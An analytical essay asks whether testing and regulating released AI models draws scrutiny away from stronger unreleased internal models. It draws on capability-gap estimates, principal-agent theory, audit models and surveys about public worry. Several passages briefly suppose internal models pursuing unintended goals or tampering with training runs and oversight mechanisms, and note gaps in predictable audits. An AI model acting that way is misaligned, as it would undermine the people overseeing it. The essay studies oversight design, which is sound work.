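# Whether oversight of weaker deployed AI models crowds out scrutiny of stronger ones

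## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

A frontier AI model is one that is among the most capable at the time. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build these models, and their employees usually work with a new one for weeks or months before customers can. Some models never reach customers. Outside the companies, most testing, regulation, academic research and public concern focuses on models the public can use. The question is whether this attention reduces scrutiny of stronger, unreleased models, or whether those models would receive just as little scrutiny if nobody examined the public ones.

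Scrutiny here means testing, auditing, monitoring, reporting or public examination aimed at finding out what a model can do and what it does in practice. Safeguards are measures that limit what a model does or what people use it for, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or filtering its output. A company can study a model closely and still run it with few safeguards.

### From training to release

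A company trains a model by using computers to adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, over weeks or months. During training, the company saves intermediate versions, called snapshots, and staff test them on benchmarks, which are standard sets of scorable tasks. At this point only the company's own researchers can examine the model, and outsiders often do not know that it exists.

The next stage is internal deployment, in which the company uses the working model but doesn't release it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) points out that access may extend to all staff, selected teams, or a few senior people. Outsiders get access by invitation and on the company's terms. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, studied Anthropic's internal progress from August 12 to October 29, 2026, using benchmark scores, training metrics and interviews. According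 to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR neither requested nor received access to test the unreleased models itself.

Release, or external deployment, makes the model available to customers or the public. The company normally also publishes a system card, a document that reports the model's tests and safeguards. Academics can then run experiments on the model, and millions of users can come across its faults. Both groups are working with the released version, with its safeguards on.

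Companies and outside evaluators do much of their testing just before public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) says this timing makes sense for products like cars and toys, where the main danger is to the buyer, but a powerful model can do harm before release. Thieves may steal its weights, an employee may misuse it, or the model may pursue goals its developers never intended while it works on their systems. If staff have already used a model for two months, a test in the week before release is too late to prevent harm during those months. METR therefore recommended testing for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest.

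### What sets an internal system apart

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and related behavior, published *AI Behind Closed Doors*, by Stix and colleagues, in April 2025. Its summary of the report lists three ways internal systems differ from released ones: lower safeguards, privileged access and privileged application.

The clearest example of lower safeguards is a "helpful-only" model, which complies with every request, including harmful ones. Companies use such models in research but don't release them to the public. Stix and colleagues give two more reasons to expect weaker safeguards inside companies. Safeguards often reduce a model's capability, and a company risks less damage to its reputation when only its own staff see the failures. They present this part of their account as speculative, since outsiders had little view of actual practice. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't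 trust them completely'*, later reported the view of Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written with leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed." This gives the account some support, but it is testimony from two well-placed people and doesn't include a rate.

Privileged access means that insiders can use a system nobody else has, and sometimes reach parts of it that customers cannot. An employee might rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before every request) or train a variant that colleagues reuse without checking it. Other AI systems may also use the system, sometimes as its only users.

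Privileged application refers to how insiders use the model. Stix and colleagues describe uses ranging from help with everyday professional tasks, to handling part of a workstream, to acting as a virtual worker that makes its own decisions on a whole project. They worry most about AI research, where the model helps build its successor and might have permission to change the code, the training data or even the mechanisms meant to oversee it.

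These differences affect scrutiny as well as danger. A test of the released version may poorly predict how the internal one behaves, even when both share the same weights. Testing whether a model refuses a stranger's request for a weapon recipe also provides little evidence about whether it would tamper with a training run.

### How far ahead the internal models are

Long internal use before release is not new. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and that it finished its speech system Voice Engine in late 2022 but brought it to the public only in early 2024. In *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues put the usual interval for recent models at weeks or months. Their example is Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced cyberattack abilities, which was available inside the company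 for at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it in April 2026.

The practice extends beyond Anthropic. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, as saying that the company's model Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available." He added that the productivity gain had moved some plans forward by six months.

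The best available figure for how much stronger Anthropic's internal models are than its public ones, rather than how many weeks ahead they are, is an average gap of about 5 points on Anthropic's capability index. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, calculated the gap day by day from late February to late September 2026, using a chart in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The chart places the public models and internal snapshots on one timeline, and dates each snapshot by the day when most employees could use it. The average rises to 5.4 if one counts the period when Anthropic had rolled back its public model Fable, and the lowest of Brinton's variant calculations gives 4.5.

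The index needs some explaining, because two versions of it circulate under similar names. The research group Epoch AI runs the original, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using a method set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners want to compare pupils who sat different exams. It gives every model *m* a capability *C* and every benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* on the same scale, and predicts the model's score as

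$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and α measures how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score one half. Fitting the formula to many results at once gives a capability estimate even for a model tested on only some of the benchmarks.

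Anthropic adapted this method into its own index (AECI in METR's assessment). It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on Anthropic's documentation. Few results link the internal tests to the public ones, so a score on one index does not translate into a score on the other. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index leans toward coding and agentic tasks (those a model works through in many steps on its own), and that Epoch's leans toward mathematics at the top end. He cites outside estimates that Mythos was on the existing trend on Epoch's index, while on Anthropic's it looked like six months of progress in two.

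Epoch AI's rule of thumb for a 5-point gain therefore doesn't apply to Brinton's 5 points. When Epoch launched its index, it observed that a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, a measure of the length of tasks a model can complete. That comparison uses Epoch's own scale, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 by definition.

Anthropic's own past trend is a better guide. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos Preview results, puts that trend at about 15.5 points a year before the recent acceleration, so 5 points is roughly four months of progress. A reader's comment on the analysis cites a slightly lower trend of about 13.6 points a year, from Anthropic's document on Opus 4.7, which would make 5 points closer to four and a half months. At 1.9 times the older pace, METR's main estimate for the period after October 2025, 5 points take about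 two months. The step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which observers found startling, was around 8 points, read by eye from a graph, so the average gap was well over half that size.

These conversions assume that METR's chart uses the same units as Anthropic's earlier documents. They also cover only one company over seven months, a period that includes an unusually large jump, so they may overstate what is typical. The chart probably underestimates the length of internal use, however, because it would not show whether a small team had a model well before most employees did.

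The gap between internal and released models may also widen. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, argues that as progress speeds up, the same delay before release will mean a larger difference in capability. He adds that the delay may also grow, since release requires filters, interfaces, legal review and arrangements with cloud providers that internal research doesn't. This is a forecast based on incentives, but a company that needs revenue from customers also has reasons to keep releasing models.

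### Three claims that are easy to run together

The crowding-out argument makes three separate claims, that a stronger model exists out of public view, that it gets little scrutiny, and that oversight of weaker deployed models is the reason. Evidence for the first does not establish the other two.

A *coverage gap* exists when one model receives less scrutiny than another, whatever the cause. *Crowding out* occurs when scrutiny of one model causes another to receive less than it otherwise would have. *Spillover* occurs when part of the work on one model also improves scrutiny of another. "Stronger" and "weaker" refer to general capability at a given date, not to danger, and a weaker model used by millions of people may well deserve more scrutiny than a stronger one.

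Suppose a safety team has 100 hours and spends 80 on a released model and 20 on a stronger internal one, a coverage gap of 60 hours. Now suppose the released model had needed only 50. If the team would have spent the other 30 hours on the internal model, then work on the released model crowded out 30 hours of work on the internal one. If managers would have used those hours for a product launch instead, the internal model would still have had 20 hours, so there was no crowding out despite the uneven split. Spillover complicates both cases. Some of the 80 hours may have gone into building tests that the team then ran on the internal model as well, and cutting the work on the released model would have left the internal model without them.

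Crowding out means that the stronger model would have received more scrutiny if less had been spent on the weaker one. Writers on internal deployment seldom claim that much. Stix and colleagues warn of a "serious blind spot" because policymakers concentrate on external deployment, but they are describing a gap, and their remedy is to extend that focus to internal deployment. METR comes closer. It recommended more emphasis on early testing, internal monitoring and transparency "instead of more pre-deployment testing," which suggests that emphasis has to be divided between them. Yet it also wrote that companies should keep testing before release, and its stated complaint, that the other measures were "much more neglected," again describes a gap.

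Patel offers an argument for spillover, though it concerns a single model in two settings. Patel argues that the problems a company must solve to make a model safe for the public are a subset of those it must solve before trusting the model to build its successor. On this argument, a monitor that cannot catch the model helping a customer with a bioweapon is very unlikely to catch a group of agents corrupting training data. This is persuasive for monitors but weaker for a filter that only screens customers' questions about pathogens, because such a filter would not protect the training data.

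A count of tests, papers or reports at one moment can show only a coverage gap. Showing crowding out requires a comparison in which the amount of oversight work the weaker model creates changes while other things stay roughly the same. This could come from an experiment that assigns attention at random, a shift in budget, or a documented decision to move people from one model to another. Crowding out can happen even if both kinds of model are examined more each year, because in a growing field the stronger ones may still get less scrutiny than they otherwise would have. Spillover is easier to observe directly, for example when a test or monitoring tool built for one model is then used on another.

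### Whose attention

The counterfactual may hold for one group and fail for another, since each has its own limits.

Crowding out is most likely among safety staff at AI companies. They have access to both the weaker deployed models and the stronger ones, and their time is limited. They work under pressure from release dates, but may not face similar pressure to examine an internal model in steady use. They are also best placed to reuse a tool built for one model on another.

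Outside evaluators also have limited hours, and they need a company's permission to test its unreleased models. Dropping a study of a public model gives an evaluator more time but not access to an unreleased one. If a company has already offered access and the evaluator lacks the staff to use it, work on public models does reduce scrutiny of unreleased ones.

What regulators examine depends largely on which event triggers a duty to test or report. A law triggered by release steers officials toward released models. This leaves a gap, but it doesn't necessarily crowd out scrutiny of unreleased models unless passing and enforcing the law used up effort that a broader law would have needed. Maheshwari and colleagues point to rules in California, New York and the European Union that already require developers to report on risks from internal use.

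Most academics can study only the models they can access. If they all stopped publishing on last year's public models, no more people would examine the internal models at Anthropic or OpenAI, at least at first. Work on public models could still crowd out scrutiny of internal ones more slowly, if easy access to public models drew researchers away from pressing for access to internal models or developing methods suited to studying them.

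No one records how the public divides its attention, and people cannot worry about a particular model they have never heard of. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs." But people can worry about unreleased models in general. Alarm over a chatbot they use might leave them less concerned about systems they cannot see, or it might make them readier to ask about those systems. Which of these happens is a psychological question, and a survey that finds more concern about chatbots cannot answer it.

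## Theory: when work on one model displaces work on another

An employer who rewards one part of a job may get less of the other parts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows when this happens. According to *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2016* (Nobel Prize, 2016), the result changed how economists think about pay and job design. Applied to safety staff at an AI company, the theory gives conditions under which testing a model for release takes effort away from testing a stronger internal one.

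### The multitask model

Their main example is teaching. A school can measure basic skills with a standardized test, but not curiosity or creative thinking. If it pays teachers by test results, critics expect them to teach the tested skills and neglect everything else.

In the formal version, a worker puts effort *t*₁ into a measured task and *t*₂ into an unmeasured one. This effort has a cost to the worker, *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂), which includes fatigue, for example, and a benefit to the employer, *B*(*t*₁, *t*₂). The employer sees only a noisy signal of *t*₁, so it pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of α for each unit of the signal. The worker adds effort to the measured task until a little more would cost as much as the bonus it earns. The unmeasured task earns no bonus, but Holmstrom and Milgrom assume people do some work without one because they enjoy working, up to a point.

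A larger bonus draws more effort into the measured task. For each extra unit of effort there, effort on the unmeasured task changes by

$$\frac{dt_2}{dt_1}=-\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Here *C*₁₂ is the amount by which extra effort on one task makes further effort on the other harder. *C*₂₂, which is always positive, is the rate at which the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. If *C*₁₂ is positive, work on one task makes the other harder, so a teacher with a bigger bonus for test scores spends less time on creative thinking. If it is zero, the bonus doesn't change the time spent on creative thinking. If it is negative, work on one task makes the other easier, so the bonus increases effort on both.

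The best bonus for the employer allows for this effect:

$$\alpha=\frac{B_1-B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1+r\sigma^2\left(C_{11}-C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task, *C*₁₁ is the measured task's counterpart to *C*₂₂, σ² is the noise in the signal, and *r* is the worker's risk aversion. When the tasks compete, the term subtracted in the numerator is the value of the unmeasured work that the bonus displaces. If that value exceeds *B*₁, the employer does best to offer no bonus, even if it could measure the first task perfectly.

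Tasks compete most strongly for a worker's time when the worker cares only about total effort, not how it is divided. Any bonus for a measured task then leads the worker to spend all their time on it. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this case to explain why home remodeling contracts rarely reward finishing on time. The owner can measure lateness but not attention to detail, and in their model a job done with no attention to detail is worth nothing. A fixed fee is therefore the best contract, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

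An employer can also protect unmeasured work by how it divides up jobs. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model with two workers and many small tasks, the best arrangement gives the hardest tasks to monitor to one worker and the easiest to the other. The second worker can then have a strong bonus because they have no hard-to-monitor tasks to neglect.

### Safety staff as the worker

At an AI company, release tests are the measured task, because they have a deadline, their results appear in a system card, and the launch depends on them. Scrutiny of an internal model is largely unmeasured, since few people would notice if staff did half as much of it. When one team does both in a fixed number of hours, the two compete as speed and care do in the remodeling example, so extra pressure on release tests should draw effort away from the internal model. But if the team can reuse its release tests and tools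 on the internal model, the same pressure may improve scrutiny of both models.

The comparison is imperfect because a bonus rewards every additional hour, so it can draw all effort away from the unmeasured task, whereas a release requirement is more like a quota, and staff have less reason to do more once they have met it. A company can also hire more people, or make the internal work easier to measure by reporting on it at fixed intervals. The result on dividing up jobs suggests a separate team for internal models. But Holmstrom and Milgrom deliberately left out any benefit from having one person do related tasks, and a separate team might lose some of the tools and knowledge that a single team would share.

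*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the theory to AI, with the AI system as the worker and the reward model that scores its output during training as the imperfect measure. This bears on how AI systems behave under testing, not on how safety staff divide their time.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how much depends on the budget and on spillover. A safety team has 100 staff-days. It spends *w* of them on a weaker released model and *s* on a stronger internal one, and the expected harm, in arbitrary units, is

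$$H=20\,e^{-w/50}+80\,e^{-s/50}$$

With no work, the weaker model accounts for 20 units of expected harm and the stronger one for 80. Every 50 days of work on a model cuts its expected harm to about 37% of what it was, so earlier days remove more harm than later ones. The best split of 100 days is about 15 on the weaker model and 85 on the stronger, the point at which one more day would remove the same amount of harm from either. This leaves 14.7 units of expected harm from each model, or 29.4 in total.

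Now suppose that a rule requires 60 days of testing on the weaker model.

| Situation | Days on weaker model | Days on stronger model | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, best split | 15 | 85 | 29.4 |
| Rule, same budget | 60 | 40 | 42.0 |
| Rule, 60 extra days | 60 | 100 | 16.9 |
| Rule, same budget, half of the work carries over | 60 | 40, plus 30 carried over | 25.8 |
| No rule, half of the work carries over, best split | 44 | 56, plus 22 carried over | 25.1 |

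If the budget stays at 100 staff-days, the rule takes 45 of them away from the stronger model, and expected harm rises from 29.4 to 42.0. This is crowding out in the strict sense. If the company adds 60 staff-days to comply, it can spend all of the original 100 on the stronger model, which then gets more scrutiny than before, and expected harm falls to 16.9.

A rule can crowd out scrutiny of the stronger model and still make people safer overall. If the rule brings a smaller increase, between 22 and 44 extra days, expected harm falls below 29.4 even though the stronger model gets less work than it would without the rule.

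Spillover can have much of the same effect as a bigger budget. If half of the work on the weaker model carries over, the 60 required days also count as 30 days on the stronger one. Harm under the rule is then 25.8, close to the 25.1 the team could reach if it were free to choose how to divide its days. If about 64% of the work carried over, the team would choose to spend 60 days on the weaker model anyway, so the rule would add no harm.

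So oversight of the weaker model crowds out scrutiny of the stronger one only if the budget barely grows and work on the weaker model does little to help oversee the stronger one. We can't tell from the example whether either condition holds at a real company. The example also assumes that the team would have divided its time well without the rule. If the team would have neglected the stronger model anyway, the rule takes less scrutiny away from it.

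### The pressure of release dates

Annual totals of staff-days don't show when the work is due. Greenblatt, in *Attaching requirements to model releases has…*, an August 2025 post for the AI safety group Redwood Research, objects to rules that make companies publish safety information before they can release a model. Companies are often in a great hurry to release, and the process is already complex. When a piece of safety work can delay a launch, staff come under heavy pressure to finish it on time, even if quality suffers. Greenblatt expects the rush to result in poor work and waste safety researchers' time.

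The worked example assumes that every day spent on the weaker model is fully productive. In a rush, 60 days of work might achieve only what 40 normally would. Those 60 days may also fall within the same few weeks, when most of the team has to drop other work, and employees may start using the next model in those weeks. A company could have enough safety staff over the year and still leave the stronger model unexamined when it matters.

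Greenblatt also worries that release requirements imply a model is safe until it is released. He thinks most of the risk from AI probably comes from internal use, so a requirement that applies only before release comes too late. Even people who know this may act as though risk begins at release. Hiring wouldn't fix this form of crowding out, because a company with that belief would assign the new staff to release work too. But Greenblatt is predicting this effect, and he gives no evidence of how many people think this way or change their plans because of it.

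Requirements that apply at release don't cover models that are never released. Greenblatt thinks transparency about these models matters most when they are far ahead of the public ones, for example by more than a year of progress at the 2025 rate. At Anthropic, the average lead in 2026 is much smaller, roughly four months of progress at the company's older pace.

He would prefer a report every quarter or, failing that, one within a set period after each release, such as a month. The quarterly report would also cover an internal model if it was clearly more capable than the released ones and staff had used it for longer than a set period. To keep costs down, regulators could limit this to models above an absolute capability threshold and let companies wait a few months before publishing.

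Greenblatt doesn't want requirements to apply before internal use begins, at least until progress speeds up greatly, even though earlier requirements would catch risks sooner. He expects them to worsen the rush, and he thinks companies would resist disclosing unreleased models. The start of internal use is also becoming harder to identify as companies' training and rollout grow more complex. He grants that attaching requirements to releases may not be a mistake, since alternatives could be too hard to establish.

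A regular reporting schedule relieves the pressure only if it replaces some of the work before each release. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises a report every three to six months on its public models and some internal ones. Zvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that these reports are in addition to the assessments and model cards for each release. In terms of the worked example, Anthropic has added a task, and the effect on scrutiny of internal models depends on whether it has also added staff.

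### When an earlier model's results can stand in for a later one's

By the time a quarterly report appears, staff may already be using a model it doesn't cover. The company is then treating an earlier model's results as evidence about a later one. Greenblatt accepts this as long as progress is slow and continuous and safety measures include a margin, so that they are good enough for any model the company has a reasonable chance of training within the next several months, ideally six months.

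If a test shows that a model is far from being able to help build a weapon, a slightly stronger successor probably can't help build one either. This inference is weak if the model falls only just short, and it can fail even with a wide margin if capability jumps suddenly.

Recent progress makes this condition harder to meet. On Anthropic's index, six months of progress at the older trend is just under 8 points. The jump to Mythos Preview was around 8 points, so it alone would have used up a six-month margin based on that trend. At METR's estimate of the recent pace, steady progress would use up the same margin in a little over three months, about the interval between quarterly reports. Greenblatt expected that if progress sped up greatly, the margin would stop being feasible and companies would have to report more often.

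Some companies plan to rely on an earlier model's results, which is a form of spillover. Anthropic expects to analyze similar models together in its reports to avoid redundancy, and to justify each grouping. This saves time, but it works only if the models are similar in the respect being assessed. If an internal version and a released version have different safeguards, results about capabilities carry over between them much better than results about refusals.

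### Why the stronger model does not always come first

In the worked example, 20 and 80 are amounts of expected harm, not capability. Harm also depends on how many people use a model, who they are, what it can access and what safeguards it has. METR agrees that tests before release can prevent many harms by outsiders, such as cybercrime through a model's public interface or the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction.

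Suppose the weaker model has millions of users and poor safeguards, while the stronger one serves a small, closely supervised team. The starting harms might then be 60 for the weaker model and 40 for the stronger, instead of 20 and 80. The best split would be about 60 days on the weaker model and 40 on the stronger, which is what the rule required. An outsider who looked only at capability would think the stronger model was being neglected.

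A model's access can also matter more than its capability. Anthropic's threshold for dangerous misalignment covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a "moderate" capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. By that standard, a model with permission to change training code may need closer examination than a stronger one that staff run only in a sealed test environment. A model's weights can be stolen even if nobody uses it, and METR considers that risk harder to undo than the risks from use, because a company can switch off a service but must still protect the weights.

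The next day of work should go where it will reduce harm the most, which may not be the model with the highest expected harm. Staff may already understand that model well, or have no test that would reveal anything new about it.

### What models of auditing add

Researchers have studied how regulators in other fields can best allocate a limited number of inspections. US agencies can inspect only a tiny fraction of the workplaces they are responsible for, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024). In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) studied a program in which OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, allocated some of its inspections at random. They found that each inspection led on average to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%. They estimate that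 OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many.

A poor choice of targets can therefore waste up to half of what a fixed budget could achieve. Inspecting where the danger is greatest was a good rule of thumb for OSHA, but it may be a worse one for AI, because methods for examining the most capable models are less established than OSHA's inspection procedure, which reduced injuries. Similar estimates for AI would also require many models and some randomness in which ones are examined, and only a handful of companies build frontier models.

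Some of the waste may come from how a single model is tested. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) used 70 test scenarios, of which 24 never produced a failure. Spreading tests evenly across the scenarios used about 34% of them on those 24. A method that adapted to earlier results used about 5% on them when running up to 300 tests, though the share rose to 22% with 700 tests. Savings like these could free time for testing a stronger model without removing useful tests of the weaker one.

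Inspections also affect behavior. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a game in which an auditor checks some of an organization's controls, and the organization, knowing this, decides how many to leave deficient. An auditor who checks *m* of *n* controls, and spots a fault in a checked control with probability *d*, will catch a given fault within *c* yearly audits with probability

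$$1-\left(1-\frac{dm}{n}\right)^{c}$$

With 8 of 20 controls checked and *d* at 0.8, the chance is 32% in one audit and about 69% over three. The recommendation is to improve detection and targeting instead of adding auditors. But *d* and *m* count equally in the formula, so the case for better detection depends on automated checks costing less than auditors.

The formula assumes that any audit might check any control. A release requirement is more predictable, because auditors examine released models every time. If the auditor always checked the same 8 controls, three audits would catch a fault in one of them more than 99% of the time, but would never catch a fault in the other 12. A company that knew which of its models nobody would examine would have little fear of discovery there. Even a few unannounced checks on internal models would change that, while only slightly reducing coverage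 of released ones.

Auditors often rely on the people they audit to report their own category. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) models an auditor who checks such reports on a fixed budget. If the budget is too small, everyone claims to be in the highest category, and the auditor does best to spend every audit there. So an uneven distribution of audits can be the right response to a small budget. AI companies also classify their own models when they decide whether an internal model is risky enough to report, and they may have reasons to misclassify them. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund relay Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a capability threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause.

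More days on the stronger model help only if the tests can detect the failures that matter. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how far a single result can shift belief under a fixed testing budget. Kaur checked eight sets of safety tests and found them adequate for frequent types of harm, but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. If trials are independent, a tester needs about 300 of them for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100 trials on average, and about 3 million for one that occurs once in a million. In the worked example, every 50 days removes the same share of the harm, which is too optimistic for rare, catastrophic harms. Moving 45 days of routine testing from a weaker model to a stronger one might therefore add little to what is known about the stronger model's rarest failures.

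Checking fewer cases more thoroughly doesn't always help. *DepthBenchCAD* (2026), a study of AI-written programs for computer-aided design, found that more thorough checks can make an evaluation less reliable when the budget is fixed, because it then covers fewer tasks and fewer attempts at each. It also found that no single level of thoroughness was best in every case.

Auditors can run short of model access, data and computing power as well as time. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) proposes measuring how well an audit performs at each combination of these three resources. Such measurements could show to what extent extra data or computing power makes up for limited access to an internal model.

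## Experiments and surveys: whether concern about one risk displaces concern about another

The public's total worry may not be fixed, unlike the number of hours a safety team has in a week. According to *The politics of intersecting crises* (Bergquist, De Roche and colleagues, 2022), when two crises happen at once, public concern about one can displace concern about the other, add to it, or be independent of it.

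Critics have mostly argued that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Crowding out would be the reverse, with oversight of weaker deployed models reducing scrutiny of stronger ones. Two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested the critics' claim.

### Five headlines about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. Study 1, in February, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. The samples came from Prolific, a site that recruits research participants, and were balanced by gender and political views.

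In each study, three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a catastrophic risk, another about its present harms, and a third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the comparison between groups.

Participants then rated several possible effects of AI. In Study 1, they rated AI's capability to cause each one. Hoes and Gilardi came to think that this question mixed up an effect's likelihood with its impact, so in Study 2 they asked about the two separately. In Study 3, they asked for all three ratings.

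The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. The table gives the headlines' effect on ratings of present harms, compared with the control group. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many, some would look significant by chance, and the adjusted P values correct for that.

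| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Effect of catastrophe headlines | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | below 0.01 | 0.051 |
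| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

If the headlines had distracted people, these effects would be negative. Six of the seven are positive, though only the first is significant after adjustment. The one negative effect, a fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, just misses significance. Study 3 didn't reproduce this fall. Its result implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.18 to 0.40, so a fall as large as Study 2's is unlikely among Americans. However, half of Study 2's participants were British, and Study 3 had no British participants.

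*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, claims that reading about existential risk "seems to clearly increase" concern about present harms. The results don't support a claim that strong, because the one clear increase, in Study 1, was smaller and no longer statistically significant in Study 3. Hoes is more cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

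The treatment was also mild. Five headlines shifted beliefs about catastrophe by about a quarter of a point, and years of news coverage might shift them more. By 2024 many people in the control group had probably already read warnings about extinction, which would make the headlines' effect smaller.

### The untested direction

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of existential risk lowers concern about present harms. Their result doesn't settle whether attention to present systems lowers concern about stronger ones, which they did not test.

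A commenter on the LessWrong essay suggests a reason why displacement might happen in only one direction. People who fear extinction and want to halt AI development favor a policy that would also reduce many nearer harms. People who think the real problem is bias may favor a fix that does nothing about stronger systems, and may draw money and talent away from work on those systems. The commenter offers no data to support this.

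The experiments did collect some data relevant to the untested direction, since one group read only about present harms. If that group rated existential risks lower than the control group did, this would suggest that reading about present harms displaces concern about existential risks. The article's text gives regression results only for the catastrophe headlines, but Hoes and Gilardi have made their data public, so other researchers can make the comparison.

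Even that comparison would be indirect, because it contrasts kinds of harm rather than models. An unreleased model can cause an ordinary harm, such as leaking private data, and a person can fear extinction while thinking only of ChatGPT.

### The finite pool of worry

Research on climate change and COVID-19 is closer to the untested question of whether an immediate threat displaces concern about a more distant one. When the pandemic spread in early 2020, researchers could observe what happened to concern about climate change.

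Many of these studies tested the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which holds that people have limited emotional resources for worry, so more worry about one threat means less about others. Some earlier evidence supported it. *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’* (Gregersen, Doran and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which anxiety about a nuclear plant accident rose while anxiety about global warming and chemical food additives fell. Other researchers had linked the 2008 recession to lower concern about climate change.

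Studies during the COVID-19 pandemic gave the hypothesis less support. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) used surveys, Twitter posts and news articles from the United States, Italy and China. As worry about COVID-19 rose, people paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. An early version, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), describes about 15,000 survey responses collected over time and 5,000 from a representative US sample. People whose worry about COVID-19 increased tended to worry more about climate change as well. Seeing the two threats as similar did not fully explain this pattern.

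*Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and June 2020. Of four measures of how serious they thought climate change was, three did not change significantly. The fourth, about the threat to "you and your family," fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Belief that climate change is real and caused by humans rose very slightly. After three months of fairly strict lockdown, 55% called climate change the bigger threat to the world's future and 33% chose COVID-19. For the UK's future, almost equal shares chose each.

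School climate strikes, the Extinction Rebellion protests and the Australian wildfires also took place in the 14 months between the surveys. These might have raised concern about climate change enough to offset a drop caused by the pandemic. Evensen and colleagues doubt this, because few respondents had taken part in the protests and those who had heard of these events did not change their views more than those who had not. They suggest that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. If they are right, the result may not apply to unreleased AI models, which are much less familiar than climate change.

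German data match the British survey. According to *Environmental preferences and COVID 19* (2023), which uses a long-running household panel, Germans became more concerned about their health and the economy during the pandemic, but their concern about the climate did not fall and for a time rose.

Bergquist and colleagues studied the question in three ways. In a conjoint experiment, Americans and Canadians chose between pairs of pandemic recovery packages with randomly varied contents. Adding the most popular climate measures raised support for a package by 12 points out of 100 in the United States and 14 in Canada. A panel study compared Canadians' views in December 2019 and May 2020. People in places with more COVID-19 cases did not come to see climate change as less important. In a framing experiment, repeated in four surveys, some participants read a text comparing climate change to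 the pandemic. In the four surveys combined, the comparison raised worry about climate change by 0.085 standard deviations, a very small amount.

The panel study is weaker evidence than it first appears. It compares harder-hit places with others, so it would miss a uniform fall in concern across Canada. Its sample also could not reliably detect effects smaller than about 0.2 standard deviations.

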